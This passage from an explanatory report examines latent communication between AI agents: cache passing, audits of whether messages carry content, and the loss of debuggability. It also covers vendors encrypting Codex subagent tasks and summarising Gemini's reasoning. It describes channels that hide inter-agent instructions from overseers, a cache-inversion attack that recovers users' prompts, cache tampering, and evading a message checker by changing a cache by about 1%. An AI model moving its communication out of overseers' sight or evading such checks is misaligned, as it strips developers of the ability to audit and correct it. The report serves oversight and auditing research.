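In the chip-shortage example, subagent A might take 40 latent steps after reading its search results. The lead agent would then receive the keys and values for those steps and for everything subagent A had read. This is much more data than a page of findings, but a developer would see only the searches and the final report.

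Zou and colleagues estimate that one latent step in Qwen3-4B could carry as much information as 236 tokens. They assume that each of the d dimensions of a vector can independently take one of three values, so that m latent steps have 3^(dm) possible states. A text of m′ tokens from a vocabulary of size V has V^m′ possible states, so it can express all the latent states only if

m′ ≥ m × d × log 3 / log V

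With d = 2,560 and a vocabulary of about 152,000, this gives 236 tokens per step. This figure, like Liu's for raw capacity, overstates the benefit, and the measured savings are much smaller.

### What LatentMAS saves

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with text agents that had the same roles, using Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in sequence. In the other, specialists worked separately and a summarizer combined their answers. LatentMAS was on average 4 times as fast as the text agents in the first arrangement and wrote 70.8% fewer tokens. In the second, it was on average 4.3 times as fast and wrote 83.7% fewer tokens. The table shows three of the tests with Qwen3-14B agents working in sequence.

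| Test | System | Accuracy | Output tokens | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | Single agent | 92.6% | 773 | 338 |
| | Text agents | 95.9% | 2,985 | 5,125 |
| | LatentMAS | 95.6% | 426 | 1,136 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | Single agent | 68.5% | 1,858 | 2,410 |
| | Text agents | 72.8% | 4,971 | 8,728 |
| | LatentMAS | 75.7% | 1,621 | 2,400 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | Single agent | 48.5% | 5,547 | 1,043 |
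| | Text agents | 51.5% | 12,676 | 9,714 |
| | LatentMAS | 52.0% | 5,454 | 1,475 |

The token counts slightly overstate the saving because they leave out the latent steps, each of which takes about as much computation as writing a token. If the three earlier agents each took 80 steps on the school science test, counting those steps would reduce the saving from 86% to 78%. The speed-up doesn't depend on how tokens are counted, and it was still between 2.6 and 7 times when the text agents ran on vLLM, a program that speeds up text generation.

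The accuracy gains are less impressive. Zou and colleagues report average improvements over text agents of 2.8% and 4.6% for the two arrangements, but averaging the differences they list for each Qwen3 model and test gives only about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. Some of the larger gains come from a competition-maths test with 30 problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

LatentMAS also changes two things at once, because its agents both reason in vectors and send them. Zou and colleagues tested the sending separately, using Qwen3-8B agents that reasoned in words but passed on their caches. These agents scored 90.1% on school maths, 68.0% on programming and 71.2% on medical questions, compared with 92.3%, 69.5% and 75.0% for ordinary text agents, so sending caches alone didn't improve accuracy. It wouldn't save much time either, because the sender still has to write every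 token and the cache only saves the receiver from reading them.

To get most of the saving, a developer therefore has to give up the agents' written reasoning as well as their written messages. This would hurt debugging more than encrypting the messages alone. Reasoning-action mismatch, one of the most common failures in the Berkeley taxonomy, would be very hard to notice in an agent that never writes down its reasoning.

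Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, report similar savings from passing caches between copies of the same model. Across eight benchmarks and five open models, their system used about a quarter to a third of the tokens and time of text-based systems. They also found that irrelevant material did less harm when agents passed caches instead of text. When they added 25 sentences from unrelated maths problems to an agent's reasoning, the next agent solved 77% of problems from the cache and 40% from text. This is puzzling, because their method assumes that a model given a cache behaves almost exactly as if it had read the same tokens. The two conditions may have differed in something besides the medium.

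Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with full text messages. This comparison overstates the savings a developer gives up by keeping messages readable, because the developer can also compress the text. If PACT leaves 61% of the tokens and LatentMAS leaves 16% to 29%, switching from compressed text to latent messages saves roughly half to three-quarters of the tokens that remain after compression. This is a rough guide, because PACT's figure includes input tokens and LatentMAS's does not.

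### Sending caches between different models

LatentMAS needs identical agents, but a product may use a large model to lead and cheaper ones for the subtasks. Their internal numbers don't match, and they may have different numbers of layers. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, train a small network called a fuser to translate between two particular models. Both models read the same question. At each layer, the fuser combines their caches into a correction, which it adds to the receiver's own cache:

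new cache = receiver's cache + fuser(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

A trained gate selects which layers get the correction. Training uses 500,000 general examples and updates only the fuser, not the two language models.

The main tests paired Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver with three senders on four multiple-choice benchmarks. In the text baseline, the sender wrote an analysis of the question for the receiver to read.

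| Sender | Speed-up over text | Accuracy gain over text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.5× | 5.4 points |
| Llama3.2-1B | 1.5× | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.4× | 3.1 points |

Fu and colleagues report an average speed-up of 2.5 times, which matches the results for the first two senders. The third sender, a base model with no training in following instructions, wrote very long messages. On one benchmark with the first sender, the text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the sender to write an average of 80 tokens. Cache-to-Cache replaced the writing with 90 milliseconds of fusion and took 445 milliseconds in total.

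Some of the accuracy gain probably has little to do with communication. Fu and colleagues also trained a fuser between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, where the second copy should add little information about a question both had read. The receiver averaged 46.4% over the four benchmarks, compared with 42.6% when it received text from Qwen2.5-0.5B and 48.0% when it received that model's cache. Pairing the receiver with a copy of itself therefore produced about 70% of the cache's advantage over text, perhaps because training the fuser also makes the receiver better at this kind of test.

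The fuser for this pair of models takes up 956 megabytes, nearly as much as one of the models. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) compresses keys and values together before translating them, and drops the layers that contribute least. Its smallest adapter that clearly beat Cache-to-Cache takes up 13 megabytes. It averaged 31.3% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 29.1% for Cache-to-Cache.

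Cache-to-Cache also requires both models to read the same text, whereas subagents usually read different things. A second version, LCF-X, drops this requirement. It condenses the sender's cache into a fixed-size summary and adds a translation of that summary to the receiver's cache. Rossi and colleagues tested it with two copies of Qwen3-0.6B on 5,899 questions. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the evidence. Each model received five of the ten, including one of those two.

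| What the receiver had | Exactly correct answers | Time to first word |
|---|---|---|
| Its own five paragraphs | 14.5% | 14 ms |
| All ten paragraphs | 16.8% | 18 ms |
| Its five paragraphs and a text message of up to 200 tokens | 20.5% | 410 ms |
| Its five paragraphs and an LCF-X message | 25.3% | 48 ms |

LCF-X reached the first word 8.5 times as fast as text. But the receiver also did much better with an LCF-X message than when it read all the evidence itself, which better communication alone can't easily explain. Rossi and colleagues trained the adapter on questions from the same collection, while the text agents had no such training. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of communication from the effect of this tuning, and they call the work an initial validation. Both models are very small, so the results may not carry over to the models companies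 use in products.

### Does the receiver use the sender's message?

Two research groups tested whether latent messages help because of their content. Both replaced the sender's cache in LatentMAS with the cache from a different question and checked whether the receiver's accuracy fell.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, published their results in July. They measured accuracy with no message, with a message about another question, and with the right message. This lets them divide the total effect into two parts:

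total effect = (wrong message − no message) + (right message − wrong message)

The first part is the effect of receiving any message at all, and the second is the effect of its content. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Any message | Content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | Qwen3-4B | −6.2 | +5.2 | −1.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | +4.0 | −2.3 | +1.7 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | Qwen3-4B | −3.0 | +2.3 | −0.6 |
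| | Qwen3-8B | −1.6 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | Qwen3-4B | +8.3 | +6.7 | +15.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | +8.1 | +1.9 | +10.0 |

On competition maths, the smaller model kept more than half of its gain and the larger model kept most of its gain when the message was about a different problem. Each test used only 40 to 100 questions, and many of the differences could be due to chance. Zhang and Emu couldn't show in any of the tests that the message's content had a negligible effect.

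The August audit, *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026), was much larger, with 500 questions per condition and five repeats of each standard test. Cheng and colleagues decided in advance to treat a difference as negligible if it was reliably below 2.8 points, the accuracy gain that Zou and colleagues had claimed over text agents working in sequence. The difference was negligible by this standard in all seven tests with Qwen3 models, which covered school maths, school science and medical questions. With Qwen3-8B on school maths, accuracy was 93.68% with either the right cache or the wrong one. Only Qwen3-4B on school maths showed a detectable benefit, of 1.5 points. Two tests with Mistral-Nemo-12B, a model from another family, also showed no benefit, but their results were too uncertain to meet the standard.

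A margin of 2.8 points is generous if the true average gain is nearer 1.5. But the upper ends of the estimates for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on maths and science were all below 1 point.

The receiver still needed a well-formed cache, but it made little difference which question the cache was about. On the medical questions, a cache filled with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, and one filled with random numbers reduced accuracy to zero.

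The receiver can solve most of the questions in these benchmarks alone, so they can't show whether a cache can carry information. Cheng and colleagues therefore invented facts that only the sender saw. Each fact paired two random strings, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which of four strings went with a given signal word. They ran this test on LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache, and KVComm, which sends the cache from only some of the layers. The receiver in the table is Qwen3-8B, and guessing would give 25%.

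| What the receiver got | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right cache | 100% | 32% | 23% |
| A cache with irrelevant facts | 24% | 24% | 21% |
| The cache from another question | 11% | 23% | 23% |
| The facts as text in its prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LatentMAS delivered the facts perfectly. When the receiver got the cache from another question, it did worse than guessing, because about 64% of the time it gave the answer that fitted that question's facts. The result held in four other models, though Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only about 85%. Cache-to-Cache delivered nothing detectable, which is less surprising because its fuser learned from pairs of models that had read the same text.

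A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that agents are sharing richer thoughts. On most of the standard tests, LatentMAS's advantage over text can't come from information about the question in the cache. It might come from having any well-formed cache, or from long messages misleading the text agents. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare latent messages with text messages, so the advantage may be real even if the usual explanation is wrong. The cache's content may matter more on harder problems, as Zhang and Emu's competition-maths result with the smaller model suggests, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test problems that hard.

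Neither audit refutes the speed gains. A cache takes the same time to produce and send no matter which question it is about, and LatentMAS is fast because most of its agents don't write text. But where the content of messages doesn't matter, a developer could save more time by not sending any. In the school science test with Qwen3-14B, a single agent took 338 seconds, while LatentMAS took 1,136 seconds and was 3 points more accurate.

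The chip-shortage product is more like the test with invented facts, because the lead agent hasn't seen the subagents' search results and can't write the report without them. Latent messages can work in such a product, but they would hide the information a developer most needs when the report is wrong.

### What a latent channel needs

A latent channel needs access to the models' internals, which rules out closed models rented over the internet, and it needs the models to be compatible. Even identical agents need an adjustment, because many models mark a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that depends on the position. If the receiver's instructions take up the first 500 positions and the sender's cache comes after them, the software has to rotate each of the sender's keys by another 500 positions. Jin, Kuang and colleagues tested only agents that share one model for this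 kind of reason. Different models need a trained translator. If every pair needs its own in each direction, ten models need 90 translators, and replacing one model means retraining 18 of them. Text needs no translators, since any model can read it.

Even a supported model may fail in practice. Zou and colleagues report small gains with Llama-3.2-3B, but Cheng and colleagues found that the same model couldn't use the caches in either configuration they tried.

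Caches are also large. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) report in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* that Qwen3-8B's cache takes up 144 kibibytes per position. In the earlier trace of the chip-shortage run, subagent A read 9,236 tokens before writing its findings. With 40 latent steps added, its cache would take up about 1.4 gigabytes, compared with 4 kilobytes for 1,000 tokens of text. Sending the cache would take about 3 milliseconds over the fastest links between chips in one server, but 36 seconds over a 300-megabit Wi-Fi connection, which is about as long as subagent A spent writing its findings.

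The receiver also has to fit the caches into its context, the limited amount of material it can work with at once. A receiver with H positions of its own needs H + ΣKᵢ positions if each sender i writes a message of Kᵢ tokens, and H + ΣTᵢ if each sender passes on its full cache of Tᵢ positions. With full caches, the lead agent would need about 20,000 positions to write the chip-shortage report, instead of 3,560. This defeats one of the main purposes of subagents, to spare the lead agent from holding everything they read. When three copies of Qwen3-8B read 120,000 tokens between them, their full caches left the receiver too little room to answer any of the test questions.

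CacheBack deals with this by sending only the positions the receiver is likely to need. After reading, the sender processes the receiver's question and measures the attention from the question's words to each earlier position. It keeps the highest-scoring positions, giving extra weight to those that matter strongly to one part of the question. It sends each position as a single vector, which takes up about one-eighteenth of the space of that position's keys and values.

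With Qwen3-8B, keeping a quarter of the positions raised accuracy from 40.7% for text agents to 55.3% and cut the median time from 612 to 192 seconds. The test ran 50 questions at once on eight high-end chips, and each question required several Wikipedia articles. Across four families of models, CacheBack was 1.3 to 8 times as fast as text from a model of the same size. The content of the message mattered, since accuracy fell from 46% to 23% when the sender selected positions using an unrelated question and kept one in 16. This is stronger evidence for latent messages than the earlier benchmark gains, because the receiver hadn't read the articles.

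Many of the positions that CacheBack selects are tokens from the source documents. It can send these as token numbers, which a developer could turn back into text. This makes the message about 75 times smaller, but Rossi and colleagues used vectors in the reported tests because the smaller message saved negligible transfer time between their chips.

They expect the largest savings when agents write long reports that other agents have to wait for, as when several agents explore a large codebase before anyone plans a change. An agent that spends most of its time editing files and running tests, then sends back a short message, would gain little. The chip-shortage subagents fall in between. In the trace, each spent 35 or 36 seconds of a 77-second run writing findings. Because they wrote at the same time, removing all of that writing would make the run slightly less than twice as fast.

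No deployed product is publicly known to send latent messages between its agents. LatentMAS, Cache-to-Cache, Latent Cache Flow and CacheBack are research systems that their developers tested on open models. There is some commercial interest, since Latent Cache Flow has a patent pending and one of CacheBack's developers works at Amazon Web Services. A vendor could use latent messages inside a hosted product without telling its customers, who would see only the final answer and any tool calls the vendor chose to show.

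## Can opaque messages be made debuggable?

Latent messages would be easier to accept if developers could find out what they contained. A system could send a short text along with the vectors, or write a readable copy when something goes wrong. Developers could also try to decode the vectors afterwards, or check whether anything had altered them.

The chip-shortage run is a good test of these remedies. Subagent A searched only for the shortage in 2026, and the developer needs to find out what instruction the lead agent gave it. The developer should change the lead agent's prompt if the instruction was vague, or subagent A's prompt if the instruction was clear and subagent A misread it.

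### Short text alongside the vectors

In *HyLaT*, each message starts with six vectors and ends with a short text. The text holds answers, commitments and decisions, and the vectors replace explanations and reasoning. Liu describes a similar division across the field.

A model learns to write such messages in two stages. In the first, it works alone on questions that come with a written explanation and an answer. It makes two passes over each question. In one it writes the explanation and the answer, and in the other it produces vectors and then writes only the answer. The training loss is

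L = α L_hybrid + β L_text + γ L_align

The first two terms measure the errors in what the model writes with and without vectors. The third measures how far apart the model's internal states are in those two cases just before the answer, and reducing it pushes the vectors to have the same effect as the explanation. In the second stage, copies of the model hold conversations and learn to use one another's vectors.

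In the main test, three copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct discussed each question over two rounds. The table gives averages over eight sets of questions for three versions trained on the same data.

| Messages | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 58.4% | 505 | 5.5 |
| Vectors only, until the final round | 56.2% | 57 | 0.7 |
| HyLaT | 57.8% | 72 | 1.5 |

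HyLaT used 86% fewer tokens than text and took 73% less time, and its accuracy was about half a point lower. The short text also seems to help the agents. When HyLaT's agents left it out of the first round, accuracy fell to 50.3%. Part of that drop probably happened because the agents weren't used to working without the text, since the version trained to do so scored 56.2%. Still, the result gives engineers a reason besides debugging to keep some text.

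There isn't much text to read, though. Three agents in two rounds send six messages, so 72 tokens come to 12 per message. If that count includes each message's six vectors, about six tokens of text are left, enough for "The answer is B". In the second round, the agents attended most to each other's vectors when producing new ones. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of their influence on each other passes through the vectors, which nobody can read.

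If the lead agent in the chip-shortage run split its instruction this way, the text might be "Research the semiconductor shortage", with the year and the request for causes in the vectors. The developer would see the same text whether or not the lead agent had mentioned 2021. A better split for this product would write the instructions in full and send only the findings as vectors. Even a detailed instruction is much shorter than a subagent's findings, so most of the saving would remain. The developer could then read the instruction to check whether it mentioned 2021, but couldn't see whether the lead agent had dropped a finding.

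### Decoding the vectors

A LatentMAS message contains cache entries for the text the sender has read, followed by entries for its latent steps. The first kind can be turned back into text. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes how an attacker with a copy of the model could do this to steal users' prompts. For each position, the attacker computes the cache entry that each candidate token t would produce, and keeps the closest match:

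t* = argmin D(K_leaked, K_local(t))

Here D measures the distance between two entries. A developer could use the same method but would recover only what the lead agent had read, which is probably in the logs already. The instruction is in the latent steps, which were never text.

Researchers have had some success reading latent steps when a model uses them for its own reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied small models that solve school-maths problems in six latent steps. They compared each step's vector with the model's vocabulary and kept the ten closest tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in order in the latent steps, as they would in a written solution.

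To test whether such a reading is faithful, Dilgren and Wiegreffe changed a number in the problem and checked whether the decoded result changed as it should. For the most readable model, they could reconstruct a full solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if each step had to pass all three. But across the models, the method worked for only a minority of wrong answers, which are the ones a developer needs to explain. The models had also learned from written solutions, and a model that developed its own way of reasoning might be harder to read.

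Developers seem able to recover less detail from messages between agents. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that look for one kind of information, on the latent steps of LatentMAS agents answering graduate science questions. A probe reading 20 latent steps of the planning agent scored 62 out of 100 at naming the broad subject, such as physics, and 23 at naming the subfield. The scores were 95 and 62 for the same agent's internal states when it wrote text, and 22 and 6 for a probe with no information. A better decoder might find more, but these results suggest that a developer could tell roughly what an instruction was about but not which year it mentioned.

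*HyLaT* offers even weaker evidence of readability. It plots the vectors in two dimensions and shows that those from the same set of questions cluster together. A developer could perhaps recognise a message about medicine from its position on the plot, but two opposite instructions about the same drug might appear close together.

The best results come from asking narrow questions. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a small network called CLR that takes a compressed cache, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability. In their tests, one copy of Qwen3-4B read invented private records, published a short statement and sent its cache to another copy. CLR identified facts in the cache with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 50% when given only the question.

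CLR can also check a cache against the sender's public statement. After reading the cache, it computes the log-probabilities of the expected answers to 16 questions whose answers follow from the statement, and averages them. A low average flags the message. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest messages, CLR caught 93.1% of messages in which the researchers had changed a private fact. An attacker who knew how CLR worked could usually evade it by changing the cache by about 1%, partly because the compression discards most of the cache before CLR reads it. CLR would also miss honest mistakes in the discarded part.

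For the chip-shortage run, the more serious limit is that CLR got its answers from text the sender had read. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of the cache computed from the relevant written record, accuracy on private values fell from 99.3% to 2.5%. The test is therefore weak evidence that CLR could read an instruction the sender had composed in vectors. Training it to do so would take many instructions whose content was already known. The developer would also have to think of the right question in advance, such as whether the instruction asks for causes, and a developer who had thought of that could have added the request to the lead agent's prompt.

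An activation oracle removes the need to choose the questions in advance. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal vectors, which it receives in place of some of the words in its prompt. It is hard to know when to believe its answers. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, asked four oracles to find a secret word that training had hidden in a model. Scoring a list of candidate words was more accurate than letting the oracle write its answer freely. The oracles' own statements of confidence were useless, but for free answers, agreement among 20 attempts was a better guide to whether an answer was right.

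An oracle can also fail to mention a concept that a simple probe finds in the same vectors, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). If an oracle describes the lead agent's instruction without mentioning 2021, the developer can't conclude that the lead agent left it out.

In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes a vector in English and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. This provides a check on the description, because training rewards the first model when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies this method to Qwen3-8B. But a description can identify a vector without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a decoder whose descriptions picked out the right vector from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although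 simple probes were better at classifying the same vectors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that training also starts from summaries of the text before each vector. A description of the lead agent's vectors might therefore reflect the user's question more than the instruction.

### Checking that a cache is intact

With latent messages, the fault may also lie in the vectors passed between agents, even if the lead agent meant to give a clear instruction and subagent A could have followed one. Yang and colleagues found a fault of this kind in LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 81.6% when the final agent had the other agents' prompts but no latent messages, and 64.2% when it had both. Most of the loss came from the correction matrix that LatentMAS applies to its vectors, and removing the matrix brought accuracy back to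 81.5%.

Tampering can do similar damage, and a readable text sent alongside the cache may show no sign of it. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) tested a system in which several specialists each send a coordinator a short statement and a full cache. Replacing one specialist's latent steps with random numbers cut the share of exactly correct answers from 32% to zero, though that specialist's statement could still look plausible.

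Their remedy is a digital seal. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the cache, the statement and its own identity, and the receiver's side checks that the code still matches. This check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. It can't detect a bad message that the sender itself sealed.

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) instead hides a faint pattern in the keys and values, which only someone with the secret key can find. Changing the cache disturbs the pattern. The software recognised the pattern in all 1,500 handoffs tested, with no false positives, and the pattern did not significantly affect the agents' accuracy. In another test, it flagged all 17 layers that an attacker had altered and none of the 19 others. It also rejected 99.8% of caches reused from a different question, so it might catch an ordinary software bug that delivers the wrong cache.

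In the chip-shortage run, either check could show that the instruction came from the lead agent and arrived unchanged. The developer could then rule out tampering, but a vague instruction would still pass. A cache spoiled by LatentMAS's correction matrix would also pass, because it arrives exactly as the sender produced it.

### Writing a copy when someone needs it

A system could also send latent messages in most runs and write a text copy for only some of them. If a run costs T with text and L with latent messages, copying a fraction *p* of runs gives back this share of the saving:

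pT / (T − L)

*HyLaT*'s trained model took 13.2 seconds and 639 tokens per question when it wrote everything out, compared with 1.5 seconds and 72 tokens in its normal mode. If writing a readable copy of the messages takes as much time and as many tokens as communicating in text, copying every run would use 13% more than the normal mode saves, while copying one run in ten would use about 11% of the saving. The system can write the copies after it has answered, so users needn't wait for them. But copying one run in ten at random would cover only about one failure in ten.

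Writing copies only for failed runs gives up less of the saving, about 1% if one run in 100 fails, but the developer has to be able to restore the sender's state. Brito and Baquero's agents sent about 279 megabytes of cache per question, so storing the caches from a million runs would take about 279 terabytes. A team could instead store the text each agent read, including its search results, and recompute the vectors with the same version of the model. Zhang and Emu found that identical reruns of their latent system reproduced the output exactly. However, they used a single graphics processor, and a hosted service that processes many users' requests together may not be as repeatable.

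Replay can give some information without any text. Brito and Baquero reran their coordinator with every possible subset of the specialists, and found that 10 of 21 correct answers depended on at least one particular specialist. Testing every subset of four specialists takes 15 runs. In the chip-shortage product, this kind of replay wouldn't show what instruction subagent A received.

To learn what instruction the lead agent sent subagent A as vectors, the developer could restore the lead agent to the moment it sent them and ask it to write the instruction out in words. The lead agent still has the user's question, so it may write a clear instruction even if the vectors were vague. The developer would then blame subagent A for the lead agent's mistake.

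As a partial check, the developer can give subagent A the written copy instead of the vectors. If subagent A repeats its search for 2026, the developer can read the copy and see whether its wording explains the search. If subagent A now looks for the causes of the 2021 shortage, the developer still can't tell whether the copy is clearer than the original or subagent A misread the vectors.

Encrypted messages don't have this problem, because the vendor can log the text before encrypting it. A plaintext copy like the one proposed for Codex would make them debuggable for little more than the cost of storage.

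## What happened when vendors hid text that developers had been reading?

A vendor could make encrypted messages debuggable by giving developers a plaintext copy, but developers can't produce that copy themselves, so they have to persuade the vendor. Two cases give some idea of how well that works. Google replaced the written reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries in 2025, and OpenAI began encrypting messages between Codex's agents in 2026. In both cases, developers had been using the hidden text to find faults, and they objected in public.

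### Gemini's reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers could read this text in full in Google AI Studio, a website for testing Gemini models, until Google replaced it with summaries in May 2025. The text came from a single model rather than from agents writing to each other, but developers had used it as they use messages between agents, to find where a run went wrong.

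VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers "blind debugging"* (2025) collected complaints from Google's developer forum. Developers wrote that they couldn't accurately diagnose problems without the raw reasoning and had to guess why the model had failed, change something and try again. Some had also used the reasoning to tune multi-step agents.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change didn't affect how well the model worked. Kilpatrick presented the summaries as a first step towards offering reasoning through Google's API, which lets other companies' programs use its models and hadn't offered any reasoning before. Kilpatrick also accepted that some uses need the raw text and said Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio. Kilpatrick could imagine raw thoughts becoming a critical requirement as AI systems grow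 more complex and need more tracing, which is close to a vendor making the argument that debugging keeps text readable.

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it still had not restored the raw text that developers had been able to read on its website. Developers had gained access to summaries through the API, which also returned encrypted "thought signatures" that an application sends back so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

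Summaries are a reasonable substitute for some purposes. The developers who tested DiLLS found more failures with summaries than with raw logs alone. But they could still open the raw log when a summary looked wrong, which developers who use Gemini can't do.

### OpenAI encrypts Codex's tasks

Codex consists of an open-source client that runs on the developer's machine and models that run on OpenAI's servers. When a lead agent starts a subagent, the client passes the task to the subagent and records it in a local log. Before June 2026, a developer could read every task in that log.

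On 5 June, OpenAI merged a change titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads" into the client's public code. MultiAgentV2 is the newer of two protocols that Codex's agents use to start and message each other. OpenAI left the older one, MultiAgentV1, unencrypted. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the first release with the change to 8 June.

At first, developers could mostly avoid the encryption by staying on the older protocol. That became harder with version 0.144.4 of the client, released on 14 July. According to *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026), this version made the new protocol mandatory for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The smallest, Luna, stayed on the old protocol.

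*Codex Is Still Open Source*, an essay about the change, describes the new path a task takes. Suppose the lead agent needs a subagent to review changes to a login system.

1. The lead agent's model writes the task on OpenAI's servers.
2. The servers encrypt the task and send the ciphertext to the client.
3. The client saves the ciphertext in the local log and leaves the field for readable text empty.
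4. To start the subagent, the client sends the same ciphertext back to OpenAI.
5. The servers decrypt it and give the subagent's model the original text.

The readable task never reaches the developer's machine. Only OpenAI has the key, so a developer can't recover the task by inspecting or rewriting the client's code.

The encryption covers three actions: starting a subagent with a task, sending a message to an existing agent, and giving a subagent more work. On 14 July, OpenAI also merged a change that removed task content from the list of current agents. *Codex Is Still Open Source* points to a commit that deliberately clears the previews of encrypted tasks.

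### What developers could still see

A developer can still see when the lead agent started each subagent, which tools and commands the subagent used, what those commands returned, what code it changed, and what result it sent back. If a subagent deletes the wrong file, the developer can find the command and its time in the log, but can't tell from the log whether the lead agent asked for the deletion or the subagent misread a sensible task.

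Vaughan (2026) quotes the analyst Pareekh Jain as saying that developers could no longer tell whether a failure came from bad delegation, poor orchestration or the model's reasoning. That is too strong as a general claim, because the commands often give a good hint and most failures in the Berkeley taxonomy leave evidence outside the messages. But a hint may not be enough to locate the fault. In the TraceElephant tests, attribution became less accurate without agents' inputs, though the text hidden in those tests wasn't quite the same.

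The change also makes it harder to improve a system that hasn't obviously failed. Many teams keep standing instructions for Codex in a file called AGENTS.md. A team that edits this file to make the lead agent divide work more sensibly can no longer read the resulting tasks to see whether the edit worked. If a subagent is expensive, the team also can't check whether the lead agent assigned it too much work. Security teams are affected too, because if the lead agent copied a password into a task, nobody outside OpenAI could find it there.

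Codex already kept some text from developers. The client received the models' reasoning as ciphertext, and when a conversation grew too long, OpenAI's servers condensed the earlier part into another encrypted block. OpenAI described this process, called compaction, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that encrypting tasks is a more serious step, because reasoning helps one model reach an answer, while a task directs another agent to act. The distinction is useful for debugging because a developer who can't see an agent's reasoning can still compare its instructions with its actions, but if the task is hidden too, the developer can see only the actions.

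### The request for a plaintext copy

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, reported the change on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's code. The title of his report, *Regression* (Remizov, 2026, number 28058), is the usual word for an update that breaks something that used to work.

Remizov proposed that OpenAI keep sending the encrypted task to the subagent, while the client stores a separate readable copy in the log, the session history and the trace. The same rule would apply to all three actions. Remizov also built a modified version of the client to show that this could work. It lets developers choose encrypted messages, encrypted messages with a readable copy, or plaintext. It shows the tasks in the terminal and limits each copy to 8 kibibytes, roughly 2,000 tokens of English.

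The servers send only ciphertext, so the fork can't copy the task that the subagent receives. Instead, the lead agent presumably writes the task twice, once in the field that OpenAI encrypts and once in a readable field. *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, a French report on the dispute, fits this reading because it describes the proposed copy as a mandatory companion field. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, writing a 200-token task a second time would cost one cent.

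The greater weakness of writing the task twice is that the two versions might differ. A tidier version in the log could then mislead the developer, just as a written copy of a latent message could. OpenAI could avoid this by copying the text on its servers just before encrypting it.

Vaughan says the proposal preserves OpenAI's protection because delivering messages and auditing them are separate concerns. That is right if OpenAI only wants to stop anyone from altering a task on the way to the subagent. But if it wants to keep rivals from training on the tasks, a readable copy would give them the text that the encryption hides.

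Little is public about OpenAI's response. Vaughan reported that an OpenAI contributor had declined the requested changes because the protocol was still under development. That description was reasonable, since a release on 21 July included work to stabilise the protocol. But in an article two days later, Vaughan (2026) wrote that the issue was still open without an official response. Both reports can be true if the contributor was speaking as a project engineer and not for the company. Neither account includes an explanation of why the tasks have to be secret.

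### GPT-5.5 and the failed decryptions

OpenAI appears to have retreated on one model, GPT-5.5. In early July, a developer reported that the model used the new protocol even when the developer had switched it off, and that the documented controls for custom agents had stopped working. By mid-July, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had apparently gone back to readable messages for GPT-5.5. Vaughan still listed the model as encrypted two days later, so the change may not have reached everyone, or one of the two may have been mistaken.

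This is the only sign that complaints restored any readable messages, and it is weak. The developer reported a switch that didn't work and controls that had disappeared. OpenAI could have fixed those faults without accepting that developers need to read the tasks. At about the same time, OpenAI was requiring encryption for the newer Sol and Terra.

The Decoder reported that several developers saw tasks fail to reach a subagent because OpenAI's system couldn't decrypt them, sometimes even when the lead agent and the subagent used the same model. Plaintext messages can't fail in this way. The developers could see that the handoff had failed, but they couldn't repair the ciphertext or copy out the task and resend it by hand.

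### OpenAI's documentation in November 2026

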